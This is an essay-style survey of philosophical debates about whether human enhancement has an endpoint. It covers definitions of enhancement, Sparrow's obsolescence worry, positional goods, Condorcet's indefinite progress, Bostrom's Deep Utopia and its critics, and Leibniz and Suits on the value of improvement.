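Kurzweil's merged civilization would eventually have no physical limits left to overcome. Whether its members could still be improved depends on what counts as improving a person, and philosophers who write about human enhancement disagree about that.

### Two definitions

By one of the two main definitions that the legal scholar John Danaher gives in *Enhancement*, technology enhances people when it lifts some capacity, such as memory or lifespan, above the population norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* similarly defines an enhancement as something that goes beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires, so steroids that restore an allergic patient's breathing count as therapy.

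Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed the other definition, known as *welfarist*. As Hirsch (2025) quotes them, an enhancement is any state of someone's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances. A change can meet one definition but not the other. *The ethics of human enhancement* gives the example of a woman who becomes extremely tall but whose life may not improve. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, consider the reverse case, in which someone tormented by memories might live better by remembering less.

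Danaher prefers to define enhancement relative to a norm, although he admits that people vary so much that the norm is hard to identify. He thinks the welfarist definition is too broad, since almost anything that leaves us slightly better off would count as enhancement.

Therapy ends when the patient is healthy, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) notes in *Yesterday's Child*, but enhancement has no such stopping point. If the norm stayed fixed at the abilities of people in 2026, a fully enhanced person would have every capacity as high as possible. If the norm rises with the population, there is no final state. Suppose the average memory score is 100 and a treatment adds 50 points to everybody's score. The norm is now 150, the treatment has put nobody above it, and anyone who missed the treatment would need it as therapy. Even if everyone reached the best memory that physics allows,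 nobody would be enhanced. A whole species can't be above its own norm, though one person can be far above it. IQ already works like this, because test makers periodically reset the average to 100.

On the welfarist definition, people are fully enhanced when no further change to their bodies or minds would give them a better chance of a good life. They could be fully enhanced with fairly ordinary abilities, if greater ones wouldn't improve that chance. They might not remain so, since a new disease or a move to a colder country could make some further change worthwhile. The definition is also ambiguous about whether a good life is a matter of degree. If a life is simply good or not, enhancement has a ceiling, because a chance can't exceed 100%, but if a good life can always be better, there may be no ceiling.

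### Ten units of speed and memory

Capacities also compete for resources. Suppose a mind has ten units of some resource, such as energy, to divide between speed and memory, and each unit adds one point to either. If it uses four units on each, two are idle, and it can become faster without losing any memory. Once it uses all ten, it can't increase one without reducing the other. Economists call such a division *Pareto efficient*. Divisions of five and five, seven and three, and ten and zero are all efficient.

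The table scores four divisions for three minds with different preferences. The first values speed and memory equally, so its score is speed × memory. The second cares more about speed, so its score is speed² × memory. The third cares more about memory, so its score is speed × memory². Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Speed | Memory | Wants both equally | Wants mostly speed | Wants mostly memory |
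|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 147 | 63 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 63 | 147 |

Going from four each in speed and memory to five each helps all three minds. Going on to seven in speed and three in memory helps only the mind that wants speed. The mind that wants memory would score 63 there, slightly less than it gets at four and four with a fifth of its resources idle. A mind that can no longer gain in one ability without losing in the other can therefore still be badly arranged for its own purposes. It can still trade one ability for the other, and whether that is an improvement depends on what it wants.

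A better method can make each of the ten units achieve more, so gains without trade-offs become possible again. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who died in 1794, observed that a machine gains force only by losing speed, whereas better methods of thinking increase both. A young man leaving school could know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had, without a better brain, because teachers had found simpler ways to present them. Condorcet expected people to keep finding simpler and more general methods whenever the old ones reached their limits.

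### When the values can change too

Suppose the mind that wants speed settles at seven for speed and three for memory, with a score of 147. Then its values change and it wants memory, so its score drops to 63. It moves to three for speed and seven for memory, which brings its score back to 147. If its values change back, it will move back too. Each move is an improvement by the values the mind holds at the time, yet it could repeat the cycle forever without ever scoring above 147.

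Some philosophers want to change people's values. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that technology has given people the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education probably won't be enough to prevent this. They therefore want researchers to look for biological ways to improve moral dispositions. If such a treatment changed people's values, they would judge it by their new values. Their approval would be weak evidence that it had improved them, because a treatment that made people worse might also make them approve of it.

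The philosopher Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks it plausible that we can only choose by our present values. These leave some room for change. People have children, for instance, knowing that they will care about different things afterwards. Blackford admits that this helps less with something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, which is one reason he favours going step by step. Small steps give people a chance to stop, although each step also changes the people making that decision.

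Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford discusses, looks for a standard outside human nature. He argues that we can already judge our nature to be a mixture of good and bad, so we must have a standard at least partly independent of it. We could then change the bad parts, as long as we didn't endanger the good ones. But Blackford points out that Buchanan doesn't say where this standard comes from, or why a being with different values should accept it.

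Savulescu's standard is well-being. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about some goods, but not about whether a longer and healthier life is one. His standard ends the regress only if well-being doesn't depend on what a person wants. If well-being means getting what you want, the mind that wants memory but is stuck with speed at seven and memory at three can raise its score from 63 to 147 just by wanting speed instead.

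Michael Hauskeller denies that there is any standard for a "better human". Stefan Herbrechter, in *Perfectibilities, or, How (Not) to Improve Humans*, considers this the best argument against the whole project of enhancement. But the argument doesn't defeat the whole project, because people who disagree about the ideal human can still agree on many improvements. The three minds in the table, for example, have no common standard for the best division, but they all prefer five and five to four and four. Without a shared ideal, though, people have no agreed point at which enhancement would be complete.

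A person who no longer wants to change their values does not necessarily have fully enhanced values, because a contented fanatic would not want to change theirs either.

### Agar's case for stopping near the human range

The philosopher Nicholas Agar proposes an endpoint for enhancement. He supports *moderate* enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or near what is currently possible for humans, and rejects *radical* enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. Blackford quotes Agar's examples of the upper end of the human range, including Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

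Agar thinks that if we fully understood radical enhancement, we would choose to stay more or less as we are. In *Humanity's End*, he defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. Radically enhanced people could therefore lose much of what had made their lives worth living, even if the beings they became had no complaints.

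If Agar is right, a fully enhanced person would be someone who got near the top of the human range and then stopped. They would still have to choose which abilities to enhance, since no body is ideal for both sprinting and marathons. Agar also has to define "currently possible" by people as they are now. If each generation extended the longest human life by 10%, each step would look moderate to those who took it, but after ten steps the record would be about 316 years.

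Blackford replies that even if our standards are part of our nature, they needn't require us to preserve it. Evolution may have produced a species that seeks to change itself. He also cites an exchange about immortality in which Niko Kolodny asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Someone might know that an eternal life would not be human and still prefer it. Agar could answer that such a person doesn't understand what they would be giving up, but nobody can check that in advance.

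Others have answered arguments close to Agar's. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) conclude that this bias does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement and may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features. A drug that kept people's memories clear into old age might be an example. Danaher responds to the argument that limits give life its meaning. He agrees that a life with no limits would have nothing at stake, but points out that forty extra years would still be finite. He adds that the same argument, taken far enough, would count against reducing famine and infant mortality.

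### Sparrow's obsolete generations

*Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes a problem that would arise if enhancement worked and kept getting better. People who buy a phone know that a better one will be out within months, and Sparrow asks what life would be like if the same were true of their bodies and brains.

His argument assumes that enhancements improve about as quickly as consumer electronics and that people can't update the ones they have. Parents can edit an embryo only once. A brain implant might work only if the brain learned to use it in early childhood. Doctors fit cochlear implants in deaf children as early as they can for a similar reason. Replacing an implant later could be difficult because surgery leaves scar tissue, and many people could not afford to keep buying new models.

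Children conceived in 2035 would then outperform those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would outperform both. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others. Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would lose out to younger rivals and regret not having been born later. Parents who refused to enhance a child would put it at a disadvantage, so each family would have a reason to enhance their children even if everyone would prefer a world in which nobody could. Sparrow suggests that a society might reasonably ban enhancements that people can't update.

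In the 2019 paper he also worries that if people could become obsolete, we would come to see them as products. His reason is that obsolescence happens to manufactured things, which have a purpose that a later model serves better.

Savulescu thinks a ban would level everyone down. He imagines gene editing extending life from 80 years to 160, and ten years later to 320. He would be furious if a ban had denied him the extra 80 years just because people born later could have had an extra 240. He also accuses Sparrow of bias towards the status quo. A century ago a normal lifespan was about 50 years, and presumably nobody now thinks medicine should have stopped there.

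Savulescu also has an answer to the regret. If parents could freeze an embryo for ten years and then edit it, a child edited today could complain that waiting would have given him 320 years. But if waiting would have meant using a different egg and sperm, the later child would have been somebody else, so the first child has lost nothing. A law against freezing embryos for long periods would therefore remove much of the reason for regret.

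In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher replies that obsolescence threatens the value of a person's life only if we value people for what they produce. He considers robots and AI a more immediate threat to people's usefulness than gene editing, so there is good reason to stop valuing people that way anyway. Enhancement could then aim at playfulness or mindfulness instead of productivity.

These replies answer the worry about products better than the worry about jobs. A woman can be worth as much as anybody else and be grateful for her 160 years, but still find that nobody will hire her after the age of 25. Savulescu says such outcomes depend on policy. He cites *Genomic Obsolescence* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2019), which favours legal and economic measures to keep people equal.

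### Obsolescence under a ceiling

Sparrow says that his concerns are serious only if progress is "rapid and continuing, rather than slow or finite". Suppose an unenhanced person scores 100 on some capacity, the ceiling is 200, and every five years the technology closes half the remaining gap. Children conceived in 2030 score 150, those conceived in 2035 score 175, and those conceived in 2050 score almost 197. Nobody born later can score more than a third above the children of 2030, or 2% above those of 2050. If scores instead rose by 25% every five years without a ceiling, children conceived in 2070 would score almost six times as high as those conceived in 2030.

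A ceiling therefore helps people born close to it much more than it helps the first people to receive enhancements, who would be the last generation to fall far behind. A society that expected a ceiling might decide that one or two difficult generations were acceptable, although those generations could reasonably object.

Sparrow accepts that each trait has a limit, and that there may be an ultimate limit, but he thinks it likely that some other trait could always be improved. Once memory could be improved no further, designers might work on patience. They could also change the balance of traits, since parents might want children with seven units of speed and three of memory in one decade, and the reverse in the next. By Sparrow's own account, the older children would then have gone out of fashion through a change of taste, but they would not be obsolete, because obsolescence requires progress.

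### Goods that depend on rank

Some advantages exist only because other people don't have them. A spectator who stands up at a football match sees better, but if everyone stands, they all see about as well as before and are less comfortable. Economists call these advantages *positional goods*. Other examples are first place in a race and being the best-qualified candidate for a job.

No general enhancement can increase positional goods, which depend on a person's rank relative to others, for everyone. If a hundred candidates apply for a job, their ranks run from 1 to 100 and average 50.5. If all of them become twice as intelligent, the average is still 50.5, and one candidate still gets the job. That candidate may do it better, but the other 99 are no closer to being hired. Most enhancements would have both positional and non-positional benefits. A better memory, for example, would help people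 do better than others in exams and also enrich their own lives. Sparrow points out that people who wanted enhancement only to enrich their own lives would still suffer if later generations surpassed them.

People could therefore keep competing for rank after enhancement had stopped improving their lives in any other way. The competition might become fiercer near a ceiling, if Hutter is right that a tiny advantage there could decide every contest. If everyone reached exactly the same level of ability, employers would have to choose by lot or on other grounds.

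People could invent more contests so that more of them came first in something, but the old contests would have no more top places than before. Savulescu would rather reduce envy, perhaps by moral enhancement, so that rank mattered less. Sparrow doubts that this would work, because almost everybody would have to take part. Anyone who gave up competing would lose to those who hadn't.

### Condorcet's two kinds of indefinite progress

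A ceiling doesn't have to end improvement, as Condorcet explained when he considered how long people might live. He didn't expect anyone to become immortal, but he thought that the natural length of life, leaving aside illness and accidents, would keep increasing. He called this increase "indefinite", which could mean either that lifespan would forever approach a limit without reaching it or that it would eventually exceed any given length. He considered only the second indefinite in the strictest sense, but he allowed the word for the first as long as nobody knew the limit. He admitted that nobody could yet tell which kind applied to human progress.

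Suppose lifespan starts at 80 years and grows every century, either by half the remaining distance to a limit of 120 years or by a fixed one year.

| Centuries | Approaching a limit of 120 | Adding a year per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 |
| 5 | 118.75 | 85 |
| 10 | 119.96 | 90 |
| 40 | a thousandth of a second below 120 | 120 |
| 100 | still below 120 | 180 |

Under both laws, lifespan goes on increasing forever. For almost 4,000 years, people live longer under the law that has a limit. By the tenth century, they are only two weeks short of that limit, and they gain one of those weeks in the eleventh. The infinitely many improvements after that will together add no more than the other week.

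People in the tenth century might reasonably call themselves fully enhanced in this respect, because another two weeks would hardly make their lives better. By Sparrow's reasoning, each generation would still be slightly inferior to the next, but the difference would soon be too small to notice and would matter only to people who wanted to hold the record.

Endless improvement also doesn't have to produce a perfect human being. The 1796 English translation of Condorcet speaks of "the absolute perfection of the human species", but Keith Michael Baker cautions in the notes to his 2004 translation, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in current English than it did in eighteenth-century French. He usually found "betterment" closer to what Condorcet meant.

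Condorcet also considered a limit that people might actually reach, on the number of human beings the world can feed. This did not alarm him, because he thought that by then people would care more about the happiness of those who were born than about how many there were, so the population could stop growing while life kept improving. In the arts, he thought that as excellent works accumulated, readers might lose the pleasure of comparing one age with another and marvelling at what genius had achieved, but could enjoy the works themselves just as much.

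## Bostrom's solved world

Condorcet thought readers could still enjoy great works after the arts had lost their power to astonish. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks a similar question about life as a whole. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it so well that no practical purpose still requires human effort, then asks what people would do and what would make it worth doing.

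### Technological maturity

*Technological maturity* is Bostrom's term for a state in which a civilization's capabilities are close to the greatest physically possible. According to *New Book Summary*, a newsletter about his book, these could include "autopotency", people's ability to modify themselves and their internal states. A mature civilization could then redesign its members' moods, tastes and memories as well as its machines.

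Technological maturity alone doesn't produce a *solved world*, since a civilization with the best possible technology could still be a tyranny. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says that AI would also have to do what people want, and that people would have to stop using it to fight and oppress one another and treat any digital minds decently. In the book he assumes all this so that he can ask what comes next. A solved world would still have positional goods, such as owning the world's longest yacht, so it needn't give everybody everything they want.

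Much earlier, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) explained why a civilization might reach maturity by proposing the *Technological Completion Conjecture*. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. He used "technology" broadly, to include languages, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping.

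He reasons that funding and fashion affect when people obtain a capability more than whether they ever do. Suppose a government pays for one approach to cheap energy and ignores another. A century later, instruments and materials developed for other purposes may have made the neglected approach easy enough for a small team to finish. Or someone may get the same result in a way nobody had considered.

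Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, and others might be feasible but never attract anyone's effort. The conjecture also doesn't apply if research stops, for instance because war destroys the civilization. People who obtain a capability may also choose not to use it.

The word "important" makes the conjecture easier to defend, because it allows minor inventions to continue forever. It also makes the conjecture hard to test. If a civilization lacks some capability after a million years of research, a defender can say that it hasn't tried long enough.

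### From paid work to parenting

Paid work would be the first source of purpose to disappear, a loss Bostrom calls *shallow redundancy*. He writes that the end of jobs would "cause one source of purpose to dry up" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). The loss could be serious because, as Agatonović (2025) observes in an article on the book, work has traditionally been a means of self-realization.

Rising wealth has not ended work so far. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps a quarter less than they did then, and that they have mostly spent their gains on more consumption, some of it to outdo their neighbours. But people who want more money can keep working only if someone will pay them, and employers will have little reason to do so once machines do every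 job better and more cheaply. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, naming priests, prostitutes and politicians as people whose clients might insist on a human being.

Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy is a culture that teaches people to live well without jobs, through hobbies, nature, sport, conversation and the arts. In *Deep Utopia*, his review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds this discussion persuasive, partly because Bostrom supports it with historical precedents. But Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as a relatively superficial problem, since the hobbies could become pointless too. He calls this further loss *deep redundancy*, and a world where this has happened *post-instrumental*.

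Suppose, for example, that a woman needs 600 hours of study to learn Portuguese. A technology that taught her the language directly would have to read the current state of her trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which changes would add Portuguese without damaging anything else or altering her personality too much, and physically make those changes. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, and that until one exists, reading, thinking and practice remain the best methods. Once the direct method exists, whether she still has a reason to study depends on why she wanted to learn.

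| Why she studies | What could replace the study | Does a reason to study remain? |
|---|---|---|
| To talk to her husband's parents | adding the language to her brain overnight | no |
| To become more patient and disciplined | changing her character in the same way | no |
| To feel the satisfaction of progress | producing the feeling directly | only if she wants real progress as well as the feeling |
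| To keep a promise to learn it by studying | nothing | yes |

In the first two rows, she has reason to study for 600 hours only because she has no quicker way to get what she wants. If she had one, she would no longer need to study, though she might still do it because she enjoyed it. In the last row, the study is part of what she promised, so she can't keep the promise any other way.

The same reasoning applies to getting fit. Hammerton reports Bostrom's example of tiny robots that could condition people's bodies while they sleep, which would make exercise unnecessary for health or strength. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, adds the example of shopping and remarks that many activities people consider valuable in themselves have a large practical component. Someone who says she runs for its own sake may stop once running no longer affects her health.

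People could try to stay useful by enhancing themselves, as Kurzweil expects them to. Bostrom doubts this would help many of them. He writes that to be the best possible performer of some task at technological maturity, a person would probably have to start changing early and change at close to the maximum speed. The resulting being would be built for the task and might have little in common with the person who wanted to be useful.

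Even in child-rearing, a machine might eventually be more patient than any parent, teach better and never be too tired to play. In Bostrom's worst case, as Davis describes it, an AI nanny also has the right flaws, so parents who insisted on raising their children themselves would always do them some harm. If they did it anyway, twenty years of child-rearing would still take up only 2% of a thousand-year life.

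But a parent's relationship with a child consists of more than services. Bostrom imagines replacing a parent with a robot that does everything better and that nobody can tell from the original. The child would be better cared for in some ways but would lose the relationship with that particular parent. Bostrom thinks people who care about truth in relationships might count this as a loss even if the child never found out. So his argument about the nanny shows that parents could become unnecessary for bringing up children well, but not that children would have no reason to want them.

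### What could remain

Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft body together. Without rent to pay or teeth to brush, people might turn into contented blobs. To prevent this, he proposes what The Independent calls "five rings of defence".

The first is *pleasure*. Bostrom thinks critics dismiss it too easily because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that many of them would change their minds if they could try the pleasures available at technological maturity. He thinks pleasure may matter more than anything else on his list. He also thinks ending the suffering of people and animals might be reason enough to want a solved world, even if nothing else on the list survived.

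The second is the *quality of experience*. People can take pleasure in appreciating beauty, understanding a difficult truth or admiring a good person, and enhanced minds could appreciate these far more fully than people do now. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that art scholars already spend much of their lives on appreciation, and that few people think such lives are meaningless.

The first two rings involve only contemplation. The third is *activity for its own sake*, such as dancing or walking in the woods. The fourth is *artificial purpose*, a goal that people adopt because they want the activity of pursuing it. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, but she adopts the goal of getting it there with a club, which rules out carrying it. This resembles Bernard Suits's definition of a game. People in a solved world could adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for help,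 just as some people already climb Everest when they could afford a helicopter.

Some people will still object that such purposes are arbitrary. The fifth ring, *ties to other people and traditions*, is meant to provide purposes that people don't have to make up for themselves. Suppose Ann wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants her to sing at his wedding. A machine might sing better, but it couldn't give Ben what he wants. Traditions can work the same way, because a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept the tradition going.

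The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten finds some versions of this contrived. One person could arrange to be sad unless a second climbs Everest, which would give the second a reason to climb. If the first person does this only to create a purpose, the climb still depends on an arbitrary choice. The wedding is a better case because Ben would want Ann to sing whether or not she was short of things to do. But such purposes can't give everyone something to do if nobody wants anything in particular from anyone else. People might also come to prefer AI companions, as some already do when they want to talk about their problems.

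The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly what a weightlifter would lift from his genes and training, a contest would reveal little. If people could buy stronger bodies, they would compete mostly by arguing about which bodies were allowed. Athletes could agree not to read the predictions, as people avoid film spoilers, and could compete in equally good bodies. This would require much more elaborate rules than sport has now, but existing sports such as golf already have arbitrary rules.

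Climbers who want real danger are harder to satisfy. Bostrom briefly mentions places where people could suspend utopia, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die. The reviewer thinks this is the book's best idea, and asks what rescuers should do if the dying climber shouts that she has changed her mind. Whatever they decide, the danger would be real, although the climber would face it only by choice, as mountaineers do today.

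Bostrom suspects that a solved world would also reveal reasons for acting that are too faint to notice now. He calls these *quiet values* and compares them to stars, which are hidden by sunlight during the day. Once nobody had to prevent pain or injustice, people might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. The comparison assumes that these values are already there. But people with no serious problems sometimes become preoccupied with trivial ones, and those living in a solved world might find it hard to tell whether they had discovered a quiet value or just become bored enough to treat a trivial matter as important.

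### Novelty in the world and in one life

A mature civilization might have few interesting things left, which would be another problem if people value them. Bostrom distinguishes what is objectively interesting, such as a major discovery nobody has made before, from what interests a particular person at a particular time.

Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the time superintelligence arrives. He writes, in a passage quoted in a review by steve.blog (2024), that it might stay at an unprecedented level for a decade or so, depending on how steep the takeoff is. It would then gradually fall below its level in even the relatively stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries might already have been made. A decade seems short. If Genewein and colleagues are right that a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of many experiments, the important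 discoveries could take much longer.

Novelty in one person's life doesn't depend only on how much their civilization is still discovering. Suppose a mature civilization knows a million important truths that a person could understand, and will never find another. A child who learned ten a day would have something new to learn for about 274 years. Conversely, someone who had lost interest in learning would find nothing new in researchers' discoveries, even if there were a thousand a day.

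A person may also run low on novelty long before the world does. A toy xylophone astonishes a one-year-old, and Bostrom concedes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than that toy once did. He expects each additional year of a very long life to bring less of interest. People could slow this by rationing what they learn. In the interview with Bi, he suggests that ignorance might become scarce, so that people would save a mystery for a special occasion, like a bottle of vintage champagne.

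The difficulty is boredom rather than strict repetition. A mind could be in a new state at every moment of its life and still be bored, if the differences between the states didn't interest it. Bostrom notes in a 2009 paper that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself, but this could take an extraordinarily long time. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> possible states, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need more than 10<sup>240</sup> years to go through them all, even at one state per operation.

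Bostrom thinks a life that had stopped developing needn't be monotonous. He compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing although the rules that produce them stay the same. People could also change their tastes so that smaller differences interested them, as wine experts learn to notice differences that most drinkers miss. And some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. Shakespeare might have nothing new to offer after a few decades of study, but a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

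### Hanson's slow era and Deutsch's endless problems

Hanson also expects that innovation will eventually be nearly exhausted and that a far longer era of slow change will follow. In a 2009 blog post, *This Is the Dream Time*, he described the present as a brief period of rapid growth and discovery that would seem foreign to our distant descendants.

Simple arithmetic supports at least part of this forecast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger. The Milky Way contains roughly 10<sup>68</sup> atoms, so every atom in it would have to support about 10<sup>18</sup> economies the size of today's, and people couldn't have crossed the galaxy by then. Better ideas can make the same atoms more valuable, but hardly by that much. So if civilization lasts a long time, growth can stay near the present rate for only a small part of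 that time.

To conclude that a slow era will follow, Hanson has to assume that a civilization tends to find its most useful innovations early and that later ones are worth less and less. He doesn't have to assume that people will eventually run out of ideas.

The physicist David Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that problems are inevitable but soluble. Every solution brings new problems, because even our best theories contain errors, and correcting an error raises questions that nobody could have asked before. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the motion of the planets so precisely that astronomers could later detect a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy but brought new problems, including what happens inside black holes. Deutsch thinks knowledge has no final state, and he likens a state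 without problems to death because it would have no creative thought.

His view also assumes that new problems will keep mattering, so that the millionth great theory explains something as significant as the tenth did. An endless supply of problems isn't enough, since mathematics alone provides that. Physics must also allow a civilization to go on thinking forever. Deutsch suggests that our descendants might be able to get energy from whatever is accelerating the expansion of the universe, but nobody knows whether this is possible.

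The reviewer at steve.blog is closer to Deutsch. He argues that people will never have had every idea, because each idea combines earlier ones and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, but about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to select any number of them. That supply would outlast any civilization, but most of the combinations may be worthless, just as most selections from 100 ingredients would be inedible. Bostrom and Hanson can accept the count and still say that the best ideas have already been found.

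The poor record of forecasts that discovery is nearly finished gives Deutsch some support. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws, and within about thirty years they had relativity and quantum mechanics. Such mistakes show that an end to discovery would be hard to recognize, but they don't show that there isn't one, because premature forecasts would fail either way.

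People might have nothing useful to do even if Deutsch is right that the world can never be solved. There would always be new problems, but machines might solve them first. Deutsch also argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and memory, which resembles Hall's idea of universality. He may be right about this too, but if a machine solves in a day what would take a person a thousand years, nobody needs the person's solution, even if she could understand the machine's.

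Hanson expects technology to approach its limits, but on his blog Overcoming Bias he considers it quite unlikely that creatures like him would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. If rival powers were still competing, effort would matter as much as ever, at least for those capable enough to compete. Technological maturity could then last millions of years without producing anything like a solved world.

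### Whose utopia it is

Hanson's main complaint about the book is that Bostrom asks what people much like Bostrom would want, namely left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Many people, past and present, have cared more about honour, conquest or having a huge number of descendants. Hanson is confident that future cultures will differ from ours at least as much, so he finds it odd to give an unimaginably advanced civilization the values of the early twenty-first century. Davis similarly thinks that a mature civilization would consist mostly of nonhuman beings, and that any humans who lived to see it would want to change.

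These objections count against the book as a forecast, but Bostrom has another purpose for it. He compares utopia to a particle accelerator, because its extreme conditions reveal what values consist of. A woman who discovers that she would no longer want to run if running had no effect on her health has learned something about her present values, even if no solved world ever exists. Bostrom also hopes that anyone who has to make decisions about the long-term future will read the book first. Those decisions might be made within a few years, by people whose values would be closer to ours than to those of Hanson's distant descendants.

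The reviewer at steve.blog thinks Bostrom has the order of events wrong. AI could take over most work long before anyone can edit a brain safely, because treatments that alter the brain or extend life need long trials. In the meantime, people would have to find meaning without being able to switch off boredom, and he complains that Bostrom spends very little of the book on that period. Bostrom thinks a solved world could arrive soon after superintelligence. The reviewer's point matters more the longer the gap lasts, and Kurzweil's record suggests that changes to human bodies tend to take longer than their advocates expect.

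Hammerton thinks the book's main gap is in its ethics. Bostrom argues that even if lives in a solved world had less meaning, other goods might make up for it. To show that they would, he would need a way to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, and Hammerton finds none in the book.

Bostrom responds to the charge that such lives would be meaningless. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If human effort is redundant, nobody can meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, which people in a solved world would have more opportunity to do than we have. On his own theory, a person's life has meaning if it has an encompassing purpose from beyond her everyday concerns, and that purpose needn't involve producing anything.

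Hammerton considers this theory plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom's account and Metz's can differ on whether the same life has meaning. A doctor who cures a disease and a patient who is deeply grateful for the cure are both directed towards something good, but on Metz's account only the doctor's life gains meaning from it, and in a solved world everyone would be in the patient's position.

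Several reviewers were also frustrated that Bostrom never says what the meaning of life in utopia would be. In the book, a dean cuts off the fictional Bostrom's last lecture before he can answer. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he wanted to help readers think about utopia for themselves, rather than argue for a thesis or sell a vision of it. He wanted them to approach the question with an open mind and some generosity, because people who decide on a future in a bad mood might choose a worse one.

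## Whether getting better is good in itself

Two beings could have the same abilities and happiness, with neither able to improve further, even if one reached this level yesterday after centuries of effort and the other started there. If improvement matters only for its results, they are equally well off, and the first loses nothing by stopping. If getting better is good in itself, the second has missed something good and the first can have no more of it, so something would be lost even in a world where every problem had been solved.

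Everyday examples rarely help us choose between these views, because improvement usually brings good results. A surgeon who gets better at operating saves more patients, and she may also enjoy getting better. So philosophers have looked for cases where the results don't matter, or where they are the same whether or not anyone improves.

### Leibniz on perpetual progress

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that people could not be happy without improving. At the end of *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason*, written in 1714, he says that our happiness consists in perpetual progress towards new pleasures and new perfections. He adds that it will never consist, and should not consist, in complete enjoyment "with nothing left to desire".

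He says "never" because he thinks the greatest happiness comes from knowing and loving God, who is infinite, so a finite mind can never know him entirely. God is rather like mathematics in that there is always more to discover. But always having more to learn doesn't show that the learning itself, rather than the knowledge gained, makes people happy. If the knowledge makes them happy, someone who learned twice as much in the first year would be better off.

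His reason for "shouldn't" is that complete enjoyment would numb the mind. He had said this more fully in *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, a short note from 1689 or 1690: there would be "only a stupor, if I were to persist in the same state, however elevated". He also ruled out two ways of changing without improving. If the world moved in a cycle, it would have no final purpose, and if it moved between equally good states, there would be no scope for acting. He compared the universe to a plant that grows towards maturity but never reaches the highest degree of it.

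Leibniz's point about stupor is a good argument for change, but not for improvement. A woman listening to a symphony passes through many states of mind, and the last movement needn't be better than the first to keep her awake. To get from change to improvement, Leibniz needs the further premise that people act only to make things better. That seems false, since people also weed a garden to keep it as it is, and dance without aiming at any result.

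Leibniz's own system also has an exception in God, whom he calls the most perfect and the happiest of substances, although God has nothing to gain. (In the early note he says that God has no pleasure in the strict sense, only something analogous to it.) So Leibniz thinks that only finite minds need progress to be happy, and a fully enhanced person would still have a finite mind.

### Suits's Utopia

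The philosopher Suits, whose definition of a game resembles Bostrom's artificial purposes, reached a different conclusion about life without needs. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell complains that scholars who cite Suits's 1978 book *The Grasshopper* often use only the definition. Suits meant the definition to support an argument about the best kind of life. In that argument, he defends the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked.

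By his definition, playing a game has three parts:

- *A goal that can be described without mentioning the game.* In a 200-metre race, it is to cross a line on the track before the other runners.
- *Rules that forbid the most efficient means.* A runner may not cut across the infield.
- *A willingness to accept the rules because they make the activity possible.* A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he had one.

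Playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits observes that adding such obstacles seems essential to games but would be irrational in anything else.

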